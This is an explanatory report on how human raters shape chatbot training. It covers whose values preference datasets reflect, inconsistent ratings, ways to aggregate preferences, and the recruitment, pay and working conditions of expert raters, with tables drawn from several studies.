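To see how this limits raters, Zhang and colleagues trained copies of two Llama models on prompts from PRISM. GPT-4o simulated a rater who consistently favors one of the four kinds of values, such as traditional ones. When it chose between ordinary answers, the trained copies expressed those values hardly more than the originals, even if the answers came from 21 different models. The researchers then had a single model write four answers "that represent diverse values". Copies trained on choices among these beat the originals about 70–90% of the time.

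A developer could hire a representative group of raters and still learn little about how their values differ if the answers they compare are too similar. For example, if every answer to a grieving user recommends time and self-care, a rater who would have preferred a reference to the user's faith cannot express that preference.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons. Its 3,603 raters came from the same five countries as the YouGov samples but were different people, hired through a data-labeling platform. They earned $28–90 an hour, depending on their country and education, far more than most of the raters described so far earned. At least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree.

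### Survey opinions before and after human feedback

Another approach is to poll language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. It compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

Their measure accounts for the order of the options. Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" to a question with four options, and the other half answers "a fair amount", the next option down. A model that always answers "a great deal" would have to move half of its answers by one step to match the group, an average of 0.5 steps. The largest possible distance is three steps, so the model scores 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. A model that always answers "not at all", the last option, would have to move its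 answers by 2.5 steps on average and scores 0.17.

The table compares base models with models that had also been trained on human feedback.

| Group | OpenAI base model (davinci) | OpenAI with feedback (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base model (j1-grande) | AI21 with feedback (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
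| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's base model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while the model trained with feedback was closer to liberals and people on high incomes than to those groups. But the feedback-trained model was further from all four groups than the base model was. On most questions it gave more than 99% probability to a single option, whereas people in any group disagree with one another. More than 99% of its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden, for example, a higher share than among liberals. On religion, however, it was closer to conservatives.

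Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups the OpenAI models matched best resembled the raters for InstructGPT, but cautioned that OpenAI hadn't published who rated its commercial models. The two were alike mainly in education, since few of the InstructGPT raters surveyed were American and OpenAI published nothing about their politics or incomes. Graduates in other countries, such as the Philippines, don't necessarily share the opinions of wealthy American liberals.

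*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied a similar test to seven publicly available reward models. The match with people's opinions depended more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, the best reward model scored 0.930 against all participants together and the worst 0.732. However, the American groups ranked in a similar order across reward models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between the rankings. The reward models matched people from the South and people with less education best, nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's models.

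The two results can both be right. A reward model that gives similar scores to every option will seem evenly divided, so it will look close to any group that is also divided. A chatbot trained heavily on those scores gives almost all its probability to the top option, so it will look close to groups that mostly agree with that option. This may explain part of the contrast, though nobody has tested it on these models. Developers also used AI judgements to train some of the reward models Elle studied, so those models' scores can't reflect human raters alone.

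### Raters, pretraining and company guidelines

We can't tell from these studies what share of a chatbot's values comes from its raters. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the later model also had different pretraining. AI21's feedback had much less effect than OpenAI's, which suggests that feedback doesn't always move a model towards the same groups.

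Some signs suggest that pretraining matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues found similar values in 21 models from different developers, which would be surprising if each developer's raters had determined them. The bias towards secular and self-expressive answers was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. The text a model learns from differs between languages, while a company's guidelines presumably stay much the same. But companies may hire different raters for different languages, and developers could end up with similar values by copying one another's guidelines or training on one another's outputs.

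In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) think pretraining text probably influences a model's ideology even more than preference data does, though they cite earlier work for this and don't test it. The Meta study, which used simulated raters, shows that preference data can change a model's values considerably if the answers differ enough. How often that happens in commercial training isn't public.

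### Whether a rating expresses a value at all

All of this assumes that raters have a preference to express. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political question again months later gave answers nearly unrelated to their first ones. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

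Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many chatbot ratings may not reflect what raters value. They place ratings on a spectrum, with non-attitudes at one end and genuine preferences at the other. Non-attitudes carry no information about the rater's values, while genuine preferences are stable over time and across wordings. Constructed preferences fall in between. People form them on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they may change with the wording. A fourth category covers measurement failures, such as a rater misunderstanding the task.

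No one can tell from a single rating which kind it is, so the researchers propose asking again. The company can repeat a question later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or ask about a related case. Large changes in the ratings suggest that the rater has no settled view. These tests would not show that two raters consistently understand "helpful" in different ways, one as informative and the other as comforting. To find that out, someone has to interview the raters or analyze how different groups use the scale.

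The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored answers to nearly identical prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs. But in more than half of those, the answers also differed, so the person may have had good reason to score them differently.

That left 44 cases in which somebody had given clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model. The researchers judged 25 of them to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences and only one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. One person wrote "Hello", received the same friendly greeting three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time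 and evasive the second.

These cases show that people contradict themselves, but not how often. PRISM's participants also scored several answers side by side, so the same greeting may have scored higher when the answers next to it were worse.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. A single researcher judged that three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. It is hard to think of a value that would justify rating those two requests so differently.

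This kind of inconsistency is separate from disagreement between raters, which is often legitimate. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples. Error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

### The filter behind the 18.6%

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests in PluriHarms. The filter they used doesn't compare repeated or reworded requests. It works as follows:

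1. Three AI models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm.
2. For each rater and theme, the researchers calculate how widely the ratings vary. They use only themes in which the rater judged at least five requests.
3. They divide this by the variation they would expect if they drew the same number of that person's ratings at random from all themes. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates requests on the same theme alike.
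4. They split the raters at the median ratio and treat the half with the higher ratios as inconsistent.

Suppose a rater gives 5 to a question about checking your own credit record and 95 to one about finding an ex-partner's new address. The filter counts the gap as inconsistency because both questions concern privacy. A rater who gives 90 to every privacy question and 10 to every money question scores as highly consistent. The filter may therefore exclude people who judge each case on its details and keep those who react to the topic.

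The filter also favors a stricter view of harm, since the raters it keeps gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than those it removes. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that inconsistent raters are biased towards permissiveness. But careful raters who see that many requests on an alarming subject are harmless would also give lower and more varied ratings. Demographic traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't single out any particular ethnic or age group for removal.

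The published percentage is unclear. In simulations with panels of five raters, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 would be about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or about 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

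Repeating questions is a fairer way to find people without settled views, and it needn't cost much. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend letting raters answer "unsure", so people with no opinion don't have to invent one.

### How pooling hides a minority

Even stable, genuine preferences can get lost when a developer combines them. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to someone who is grieving. Reply A is secular and reply B mentions the person's faith. Sixty raters slightly prefer A, by 2 points on the reward model's scale. The other forty find A cold and prefer B by 10 points.

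If everyone chooses their favorite, A wins 60% of the ratings and gets a learned lead of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, even though the raters prefer B by an average of (40 × 10 − 60 × 2)/100 = 2.8 points. A still wins 53% of the ratings if people sometimes choose against their preference, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. The 60 raters who prefer A by 2 points then choose it 88% of the time, and the 40 who prefer B by 10 points almost always choose B.

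It's debatable whether B should win. Elections also count weak and strong preferences equally, and people who feel strongly aren't necessarily right. But a developer who sees only the choices can't consider the question, because the ratings would look the same if the forty had hardly cared.

One remedy is to ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, as Anthropic did and as PRISM did with a slider. But people use scales differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 95.

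### Using response times to measure strength of preference

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose recording how long each choice takes. Their method uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of quick decisions. The model treats a decision as a random walk that starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each answer. A preference makes the walk drift towards the preferred answer, and the person chooses an answer when the walk reaches its boundary. A stronger preference makes the drift faster, so the person usually chooses sooner.

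If v is the speed of the drift and b is the distance to each boundary, the average time to decide is

(b/v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as bv grows. The probability of choosing the preferred answer is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of 2bv. With b set to 1, the raters who prefer A by 2 points have a drift of 1 and take 0.76 units of time on average. Those who prefer B by 10 points have a drift of 5 and take 0.20 units, so they decide almost four times as fast.

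Echenique and colleagues first estimate b from the response times, giving most weight to the fastest ones. They then weight each choice by its response time. With b at 1, a choice made after 0.20 units counts about ten times as much as one made after 0.76. They prove that, with enough ratings, the weighted average approaches the true average preference. In the example, it would favor B. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which rating, and it works even if each person rates only once.

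The proof assumes that the drift-diffusion model is correct and that b, the amount of evidence a person needs before choosing, is the same for everyone. But cautious people wait for more evidence, which makes their strong preferences look weak. The researchers discuss adjustments for this and for the time people need to take in the options.

They tested the method on simulated data and on 13,793 choices that 98 people had made between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. On the real choices, the similarity between the estimated and the actual average preference (1 is a perfect match) was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993–0.994 without them. The improvement was consistent but small, because the ordinary method already worked well.

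Comparing chatbot answers takes much longer than choosing between two sums of money. Raters spend most of that time reading and checking, so it varies with the length of the answers and how fast the rater reads. A rater might also be interrupted. Worse, someone who clicks without reading would appear to have very strong opinions, and the method would give their ratings extra weight. A developer would have to remove careless raters first and probably start timing only after a rater had finished reading. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so researchers would have to collect new data to test the method on chatbot answers.

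### Three roles for a rater

A developer may need representative raters, consistent ones or experts, depending on what it wants their ratings for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, they extend the researchers' judgment, which fits OpenAI's use of them. In the second, they provide independent evidence, which fits Anthropic's use. In the third, they have authority to decide how a chatbot should behave because they represent the public.

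| Role | Question for the rater | Suitable raters | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer would the company choose? | People trained in the company's guidelines | Agreement with the company's own choices |
| Evidence about facts | Which answer is correct? | People who know the subject | Agreement among qualified raters, or with verified answers |
| Authority | How should the chatbot behave? | A random or representative sample of the public | Whether the sample is representative |

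Raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, for example whether most people would find a joke offensive. This takes either a representative sample or people who know the community well. PRISM and Community Alignment serve this purpose better than the third role, in which raters have authority. That role would require a company to accept raters' decisions even when it disagreed, and neither dataset binds anyone to do so.

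Authority requires no professional training, though people need enough time and information to form a view. Evidence about facts does require knowledge, but experts from similar backgrounds can share blind spots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, by the philosophers Barman, Lohse and de Regt, gives an example from the study of primates. Researchers had credited males with shaping social hierarchies until more women entered the field and drew attention to the role of females.

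One answer can raise questions that call for different kinds of raters. If a user asks about assisted dying, a lawyer can judge whether the chatbot has described the law correctly, and a trained contractor can judge whether the answer follows company policy. The public could reasonably decide whether a chatbot should express an opinion on the subject. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate ratings for such questions, from different people if necessary, instead of a single overall choice.

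The role also affects how a company should treat inconsistent raters. If a pharmacist gives two different verdicts on the same dose, those ratings are poor evidence about the dose, and the company has good reason to discard them. But if raters are supposed to speak for the public, removing everyone without a settled opinion makes the sample less representative, because many members of the public don't have one.

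## Doctors, lawyers and scientists hired as raters

AI developers increasingly pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and other professionals for judgments that general raters can't make. These experts usually work as contractors for a vendor and often don't know which developer will use their work.

Josh Dzieza's 2026 investigation for The Verge, based on interviews with more than 30 workers, traces the demand for professional raters to worries in about 2025 that progress in AI was slowing. Training on general raters' grades had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful, except in programming, where work can be checked automatically. Developers then began paying professionals to define good work in fields without such checks.

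### Recruitment and interviews by AI

Mercor began in 2023 as a service matching overseas engineers with technology companies. It soon switched to supplying workers to AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. Its competitor Surge AI supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and has hundreds of thousands of workers, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, started placing its users in AI training work in 2025. On Prolific, the British site that supplied people for many of the experiments described above, experts now make up 30% of participants, PYMNTS reported in October 2026.

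Vendors use the word "expert" broadly. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* lists professions including litigators, doctors, air traffic controllers and improv actors. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CBS that the company also hires chess champions and wine hobbyists.

Applicants to Mercor first talk to an AI on video for about 20 minutes. The company had assessed 468,000 people by February 2025, according to Contrary Research, which writes for investors. Mercor says it accepts 1–2% of applicants. A former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya found that the AI seemed to have read her résumé and asked specific questions about it. A few applicants also have to share their screen and show their work, according to *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint.

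The Turkish news site bianet reports that such interviewers also count filler words and words per minute, and use cadence and enunciation to judge how logically a candidate thinks. If so, they risk mistaking fluency for expertise, as raters do when they prefer a fluent wrong answer. A good toxicologist may speak slowly, especially in a second language. Even a well-designed interview can't show whether someone will still check citations carefully after six hours of work.

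### Writing problems and scoring guides

Many of these professionals rarely choose between two answers. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, then the ideal answer to each, then a rubric for grading answers. Others check the rubrics, grade answers with them, or write out the reasoning that leads to an ideal answer. According to the introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, AI labs need rubrics more than raw text.

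HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics to score medical answers. OpenAI had 262 doctors, who between them had practised in 60 countries, write criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes a fault. An AI model checks which criteria an answer meets, adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total.

A doctor might write three criteria for a question about chest pain: 7 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and −5 for inventing a drug dose. An answer that recommends the ambulance but invents a dose gets 7 − 5 = 2 of the 10 possible points, a score of 0.2. A developer may grade thousands of answers with this rubric without the doctor having to read any of them.

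A rubric therefore applies an expert's knowledge to many more answers than a preference rating does, along with the expert's oversights. If the doctor forgets to mention aspirin allergies, no answer loses points for ignoring them. HealthBench is a test, but developers can use similar rubrics to reward a model during training, and the model would then learn to make the same omissions.

Developers often want problems that their models can't yet solve, which workers call "stumpers". One retail expert told Dzieza about trying to find inventory dashboards that a model couldn't build, which is harder than it sounds because models fail in unexpected places. In projects that Mercor calls world-building, a team of lawyers or consultants spends days inventing the emails, slides and forecasts of a fictional company. A second team uses these documents to write problems for the model. *Geophysics Expert*,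 a December 2026 Mercor listing on AITraining.jobs, offers $80–90 an hour for designing and reviewing tests based on real mineral exploration data.

Professionals still do some rating that requires no special knowledge. For her second project, Katya judged conversations between chatbots and real users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising English.

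### Advertised and actual pay

The widest set of pay figures comes from Deel, which handles contracts and payroll for international workers. Deel profits from cross-border hiring, but it isn't trying to fill these jobs. Tarre (2026) explains in *AI trainer hiring surges as firms tap global talent* that Deel's report draws on more than a million contracts at 37,000 companies. Deel counted more than 70,000 AI trainers, from data labelers to physicians, at the end of 2025.

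| Group | Dollars per hour | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30.3% of AI trainers | 15–20 | Deel's data, 2025 |
| 19.1% of AI trainers | 50–75 | Deel's data, 2025 |
| 6.1% of AI trainers | 100 or more | Deel's data, 2025 |
| Average AI trainer | 31 | Mercor's summary of data from job sites |
| Average on Mercor | 105–125 | Mercor's statements, 2026 |
| Generalists on Mercor | 50 | Advertised |
| Lawyers on Mercor | 60–150 | Advertised |
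| Doctors on Mercor | 110–250 | Advertised |

*Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026), which gives Deel's figures, leaves out the remaining 44% of trainers, so we can't calculate an overall average. In the US, where 58% of the trainers work, the median is $50 an hour for men and $30 for women, so the median for all US trainers is somewhere in between. Deel attributes the pay gap to specialization, since women hold 55% of the psychologist roles but only 26% of the mathematician roles. Both medians are well above the $15 an hour that respondents reported in TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union's survey of US data workers.

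Press reports tend to lead with the highest rates. PYMNTS mentions an offer of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, and CBS mentions one of up to $350 for a psychiatry expert. A February 2026 column is titled *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* In Deel's data, only about one trainer in 16 earns $100 an hour or more.

An advertised rate also doesn't show how many hours of work are available. Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day and that about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. That comes to roughly $670 per person a week if it pays five days a week, or $930 if it pays every day. At $111 an hour, the average given on Mercor's website, this would be six to eight and a half hours of work a week. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different reports, and some people work full-time while others do one task.

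Some people earn the advertised rates. An Italian lawyer told Fast Company his assignments start at about $80 an hour, and a doctor said Mercor's rate matched his medical pay. A playwright told Dzieza about making $10,000 a month. But Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose essay Longreads (2026) excerpts, was hired and dropped by seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026.

Mercor also runs lower-paid projects. In 2025 about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In November Mercor ended the project and invited them to do what workers described as the same job for $16 an hour. Mercor said the new rate would "offer greater earning stability", with steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours, according to Business Insider. At $16, a worker would need 31% more hours to earn the same amount.

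### GPQA and the value of a half-hour search

The case for paying more for expert raters depends on how much better they judge answers. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got about 65% right. People with similar qualifications in other fields got only 34% right, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

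The researchers paid question writers bonuses for questions that experts could answer and non-experts couldn't, so the gap between the two groups would be smaller on ordinary prompts. Still, GPQA is strong evidence that more time and a search engine can't always replace training in a subject. The non-experts had twice as long as the longest time limit one GlobalLogic rater had by 2025.

GPQA's scores can be used to estimate how often raters would pick a right answer over a wrong one, although GPQA didn't ask anyone to compare chatbot answers. If people either know the answer or guess, non-experts would know it 12% of the time, since 0.12 + 0.88/4 = 0.34, and experts 53% of the time. Given one right answer and one wrong one, non-experts would then choose correctly 56% of the time (0.12 + 0.88/2) and experts 77%. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to score the right answer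 0.24 higher than the wrong one with non-experts and 1.19 higher with experts.

If non-experts made their mistakes independently, matching one expert would take a vote among about 37 of them. At $15 an hour and half an hour each, they would cost about $280, whereas an expert who took just as long at $150 an hour would cost $75. This comparison favors the non-experts, because it assumes that they guess at random when they don't know. If they choose the more fluent answer instead, adding votes won't correct the result.

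### Experts and crowdworkers on the same conversations

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared the ratings of three communication experts with those of crowdworkers and three AI models. The experts used 21 questions to rate replies in 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

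| Does the reply … | Experts with one another | Crowdworkers with experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

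Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts thought dismissed the person's feelings. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed with the experts, one thought it validated the feelings, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, and one thought it showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give people credit for good intentions, while experts look at what the message does.

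Even after an hour of training, the crowdworkers who judged whether replies explored the person's feelings agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap, which suggests that they shared a tendency to be generous. They did better on the question about warmth, perhaps because most people can recognize warmth without studying it.

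The table's comparison favors Gemini, which appears slightly better than the experts. The researchers compared each expert with one other expert, but compared Gemini and the crowdworkers with the median of all three experts, which is less affected by any one expert's quirks.

People wrote all the replies in this study, but *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a dataset, MultiPref, that could support a similar comparison for chatbot answers. In MultiPref, two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers rated each of 10,461 pairs of answers. For evaluation, however, *ResponseRank* combines the ratings by majority vote and leaves out ties. If both experts choose one answer and both crowdworkers choose the other, the vote is a tie, so the evaluation would skip the pairs on which expertise made the clearest difference.

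### What specialists added to HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia that researchers can use to compare reward models trained on specialists' ratings with those trained on generalists' ratings. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries rated about 40,000 pairs of answers. Scale AI recruited the raters for general, scientific and programming prompts, and a company called Translated recruited those for other languages. Raters of scientific prompts needed a degree in a relevant subject, and raters of code needed work experience as software engineers.

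Three to five people judged each pair independently on a six-point scale that didn't allow ties, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. Nvidia encouraged them to check facts on the web but banned AI tools. It then kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and threw out the pair if even those three differed too much.

After this filtering, agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.894 for science and 0.896 for general prompts. These figures are weak evidence of the specialists' skill, because keeping the three closest ratings raises agreement even among people who know nothing about the subject. If five people toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always match. The effect is weaker on Nvidia's scale, which has more options. The filter can also remove the one rater who noticed an error.

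The trained reward models are more informative. Wang and colleagues tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two sets of paired answers in which one is known to be better:

| Ratings used for training | Pairs collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| All three | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
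| Other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The science specialists' ratings produced a reward model about as good as the generalists' did, from roughly a quarter as many pairs. Each specialist rating may have been more useful, but the two groups rated answers to different prompts, and the last few thousand ratings in a large dataset often add little. A fair test would have both groups rate the same pairs and train one reward model on each group's ratings.

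Of the reward models trained on the three English groups' ratings, the software engineers' did worst on JudgeBench's coding problems. It got 23 of the 42 problems right (54.8%), compared with 25 (59.5%) for the generalists' model and 28 (66.7%) for the scientists'. With so few problems, chance could explain the differences. Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions may also have contributed, because they told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the test counts only correctness.

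Those instructions may have led the reward model to favor longer, tidier answers. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, where only the wrong answer has extra length or formatting, the model trained on the engineers' ratings chose correctly 52.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the generalists' ratings and 70.1% for the scientists'. The best overall result on RM-Bench came from raters whom Translated had hired for their languages rather than their subject knowledge, mainly because length had less effect on their reward model's choices. Hiring experts therefore doesn't remove the bias towards length, and the instructions they get can matter as much as their qualifications.

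### Disagreement, taste and the limits of a degree

Experts also disagree with one another, more on some questions than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their agreement was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how much it reframed the situation, but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user's position. Endorsement is the judgment most relevant to sycophancy, so two experts may be too few to train a model against sycophancy. With only 60 replies, these estimates are imprecise, and the 0.69 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.85.

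Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed most on things a reader can point to in a reply, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of someone's feelings, where median agreement was 0.29. Developers can reduce this kind of disagreement by asking raters clearer questions, but that doesn't help when doctors disagree because the medical evidence is weak or because they practise in countries with different guidelines. HealthBench's doctors also sometimes disagreed on whether an answer met a criterion, so OpenAI compared its AI grader with individual doctors instead of treating any one of them as right.

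What experts approve of may also differ from what users want. For nine of the questions in Kumar and colleagues' study, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. Crowdworkers came closer to these ratings than experts did on six of the nine, with a median agreement of 0.33 against the experts' 0.11. Crowdworkers may be better judges of comfort, or they and the support seekers may both have been polite and given high marks, as Kumar and colleagues point out. A reply can also feel good without helping. A developer therefore has to decide whether to measure how a reply felt or whether it followed good practice, and hire raters accordingly.

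A degree helps only with questions in the right field. The non-experts in GPQA were highly educated scientists, but they did little better than guessing outside their own subjects. Nvidia required a degree in a relevant subject for its whole science category, but this doesn't guarantee that a physics question reached a physicist. GlobalLogic's "super raters" similarly got the title for their level of education. Scale AI advertises its number of PhDs, but it would be more useful to know how often it matches a prompt to someone who studied the subject.

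### Shorter tasks and unpaid overruns

Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as a project went on. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, but it also required her to stump the model, allowed no extra time and paid $8 an hour less. The retail expert's target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half.

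Software called Insightful tracks working time to the second and can deduct minutes it classifies as unproductive. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris saw colleagues admit in the group chat that they had exceeded the target, then disappear from the project the next day. He began switching the software off while he read instructions and finished long tasks unpaid. If the retail expert had kept spending eight hours on a task but claimed only three and a half, a rate of $50 an hour would have fallen to about $22.

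Victoria, a communications specialist who spoke to bianet under a changed name, worked for a vendor that the site doesn't identify. The client sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the number of workers tripled. Her paid hours dropped from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks combined. She spent much of the remaining time refreshing the page in case a task appeared, also without pay.

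These conditions can make the data worse even when the workers are well qualified. After the second cut to her target time, the retail expert asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her problems harder, then had another chatbot make the text sound more human. Her employer was paying for an expert's knowledge of where models fail, but got problems based partly on chatbots' guesses. This would be hard to detect, since the obvious test of a problem is whether the target model fails to solve it.

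The accounts come from workers who chose to talk to journalists, and several had lost work to AI before they joined, so they may be unhappier than most raters. But workers at different vendors describe the same pattern, and Google's contractors, who were paid much less, reported a similar one.

Data companies say they need the tracking software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. A Mercor spokeswoman said that some contractors had been caught using it. In reply to Fowler's essay, Mercor said it gives workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". This reply addresses projects that end abruptly but doesn't address deadlines that are too short for the task.

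According to bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, and Surge AI faces class-action claims of wage theft. Neither case has established how unpaid time affects the quality of ratings.

### When the model knows more than the expert

Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI. Dagens PS, drawing on a 2026 Fast Company report, says he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT and gets the answer in half an hour. As models improve, problems they can't solve take longer to find, which makes the shrinking time limits at Mercor harder to meet.

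An expert's rating can be less useful when the model is more accurate than the expert. Suppose a specialist is right about 80% of questions in their field and a model about 95%, and they make mistakes independently. The specialist is right and the model wrong on 4% of questions, and the model is right and the specialist wrong on 19%. When the two disagree, the specialist is therefore right only about one time in six. A specialist who marks down every answer that conflicts with their own opinion would mostly teach the model mistakes.

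Experts can rate answers more accurately if they check the model's reasoning instead of comparing its conclusion with their own. A mathematician may be able to verify in an hour a proof that would have taken months to find. In medicine or law, checking is often no easier than answering, because the expert has to find out which studies or precedents the model overlooked.

AI models are also becoming competitive as raters. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), three domain experts from each of four online communities compared model-written replies with real ones, on 200 examples in total. The combined judgments of AI models matched the experts' majority view about 78% of the time, and the paper concludes that they were at least as reliable as an additional human rater. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models and crowdworkers with human coders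 on ordinary text labeling, using 20 texts from each of 14 papers. The models agreed with the coders more closely than the crowdworkers did for 11 of the 14 papers.

Such results threaten the jobs of general raters sooner than those of specialists, because someone still has to decide what the AI judges should agree with. Sarah Gumpinger, who co-founded a company that uses AI to give feedback to trainee professionals, told Cunningham that senior specialists first have to write down in detail what they expect of a learner at each stage. She said the AI's feedback was vague or its standards were too low without these descriptions, but that with them its accuracy is in the high nineties, better than that of human graders.

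Specialists shorten this kind of work by succeeding at it. Once a rubric lets a model grade trainee accountants reliably, the company needs the accountant again only when the standards change or the model fails in a new way. In a passage that Longreads quotes, Dzieza expects any job of this kind to last only until models can imitate it, and points out that people need years to acquire another expertise to sell.

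## Giving raters search engines and AI assistants

Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers have also tried giving ordinary raters tools, such as a search engine or an AI assistant that looks up facts and points out mistakes. These tools can fill some gaps in raters' knowledge, but they rarely make up for too little time, and an assistant can lead raters into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone.

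### Checking politicians' statements with a search engine

In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), Roitero, Soprano and colleagues had about 600 American workers on Mechanical Turk check 180 statements by politicians, 120 from the US fact-checking site PolitiFact and 60 from an Australian fact-checking team. One was a claim that Florida ranks first in the nation for access to free prekindergarten.

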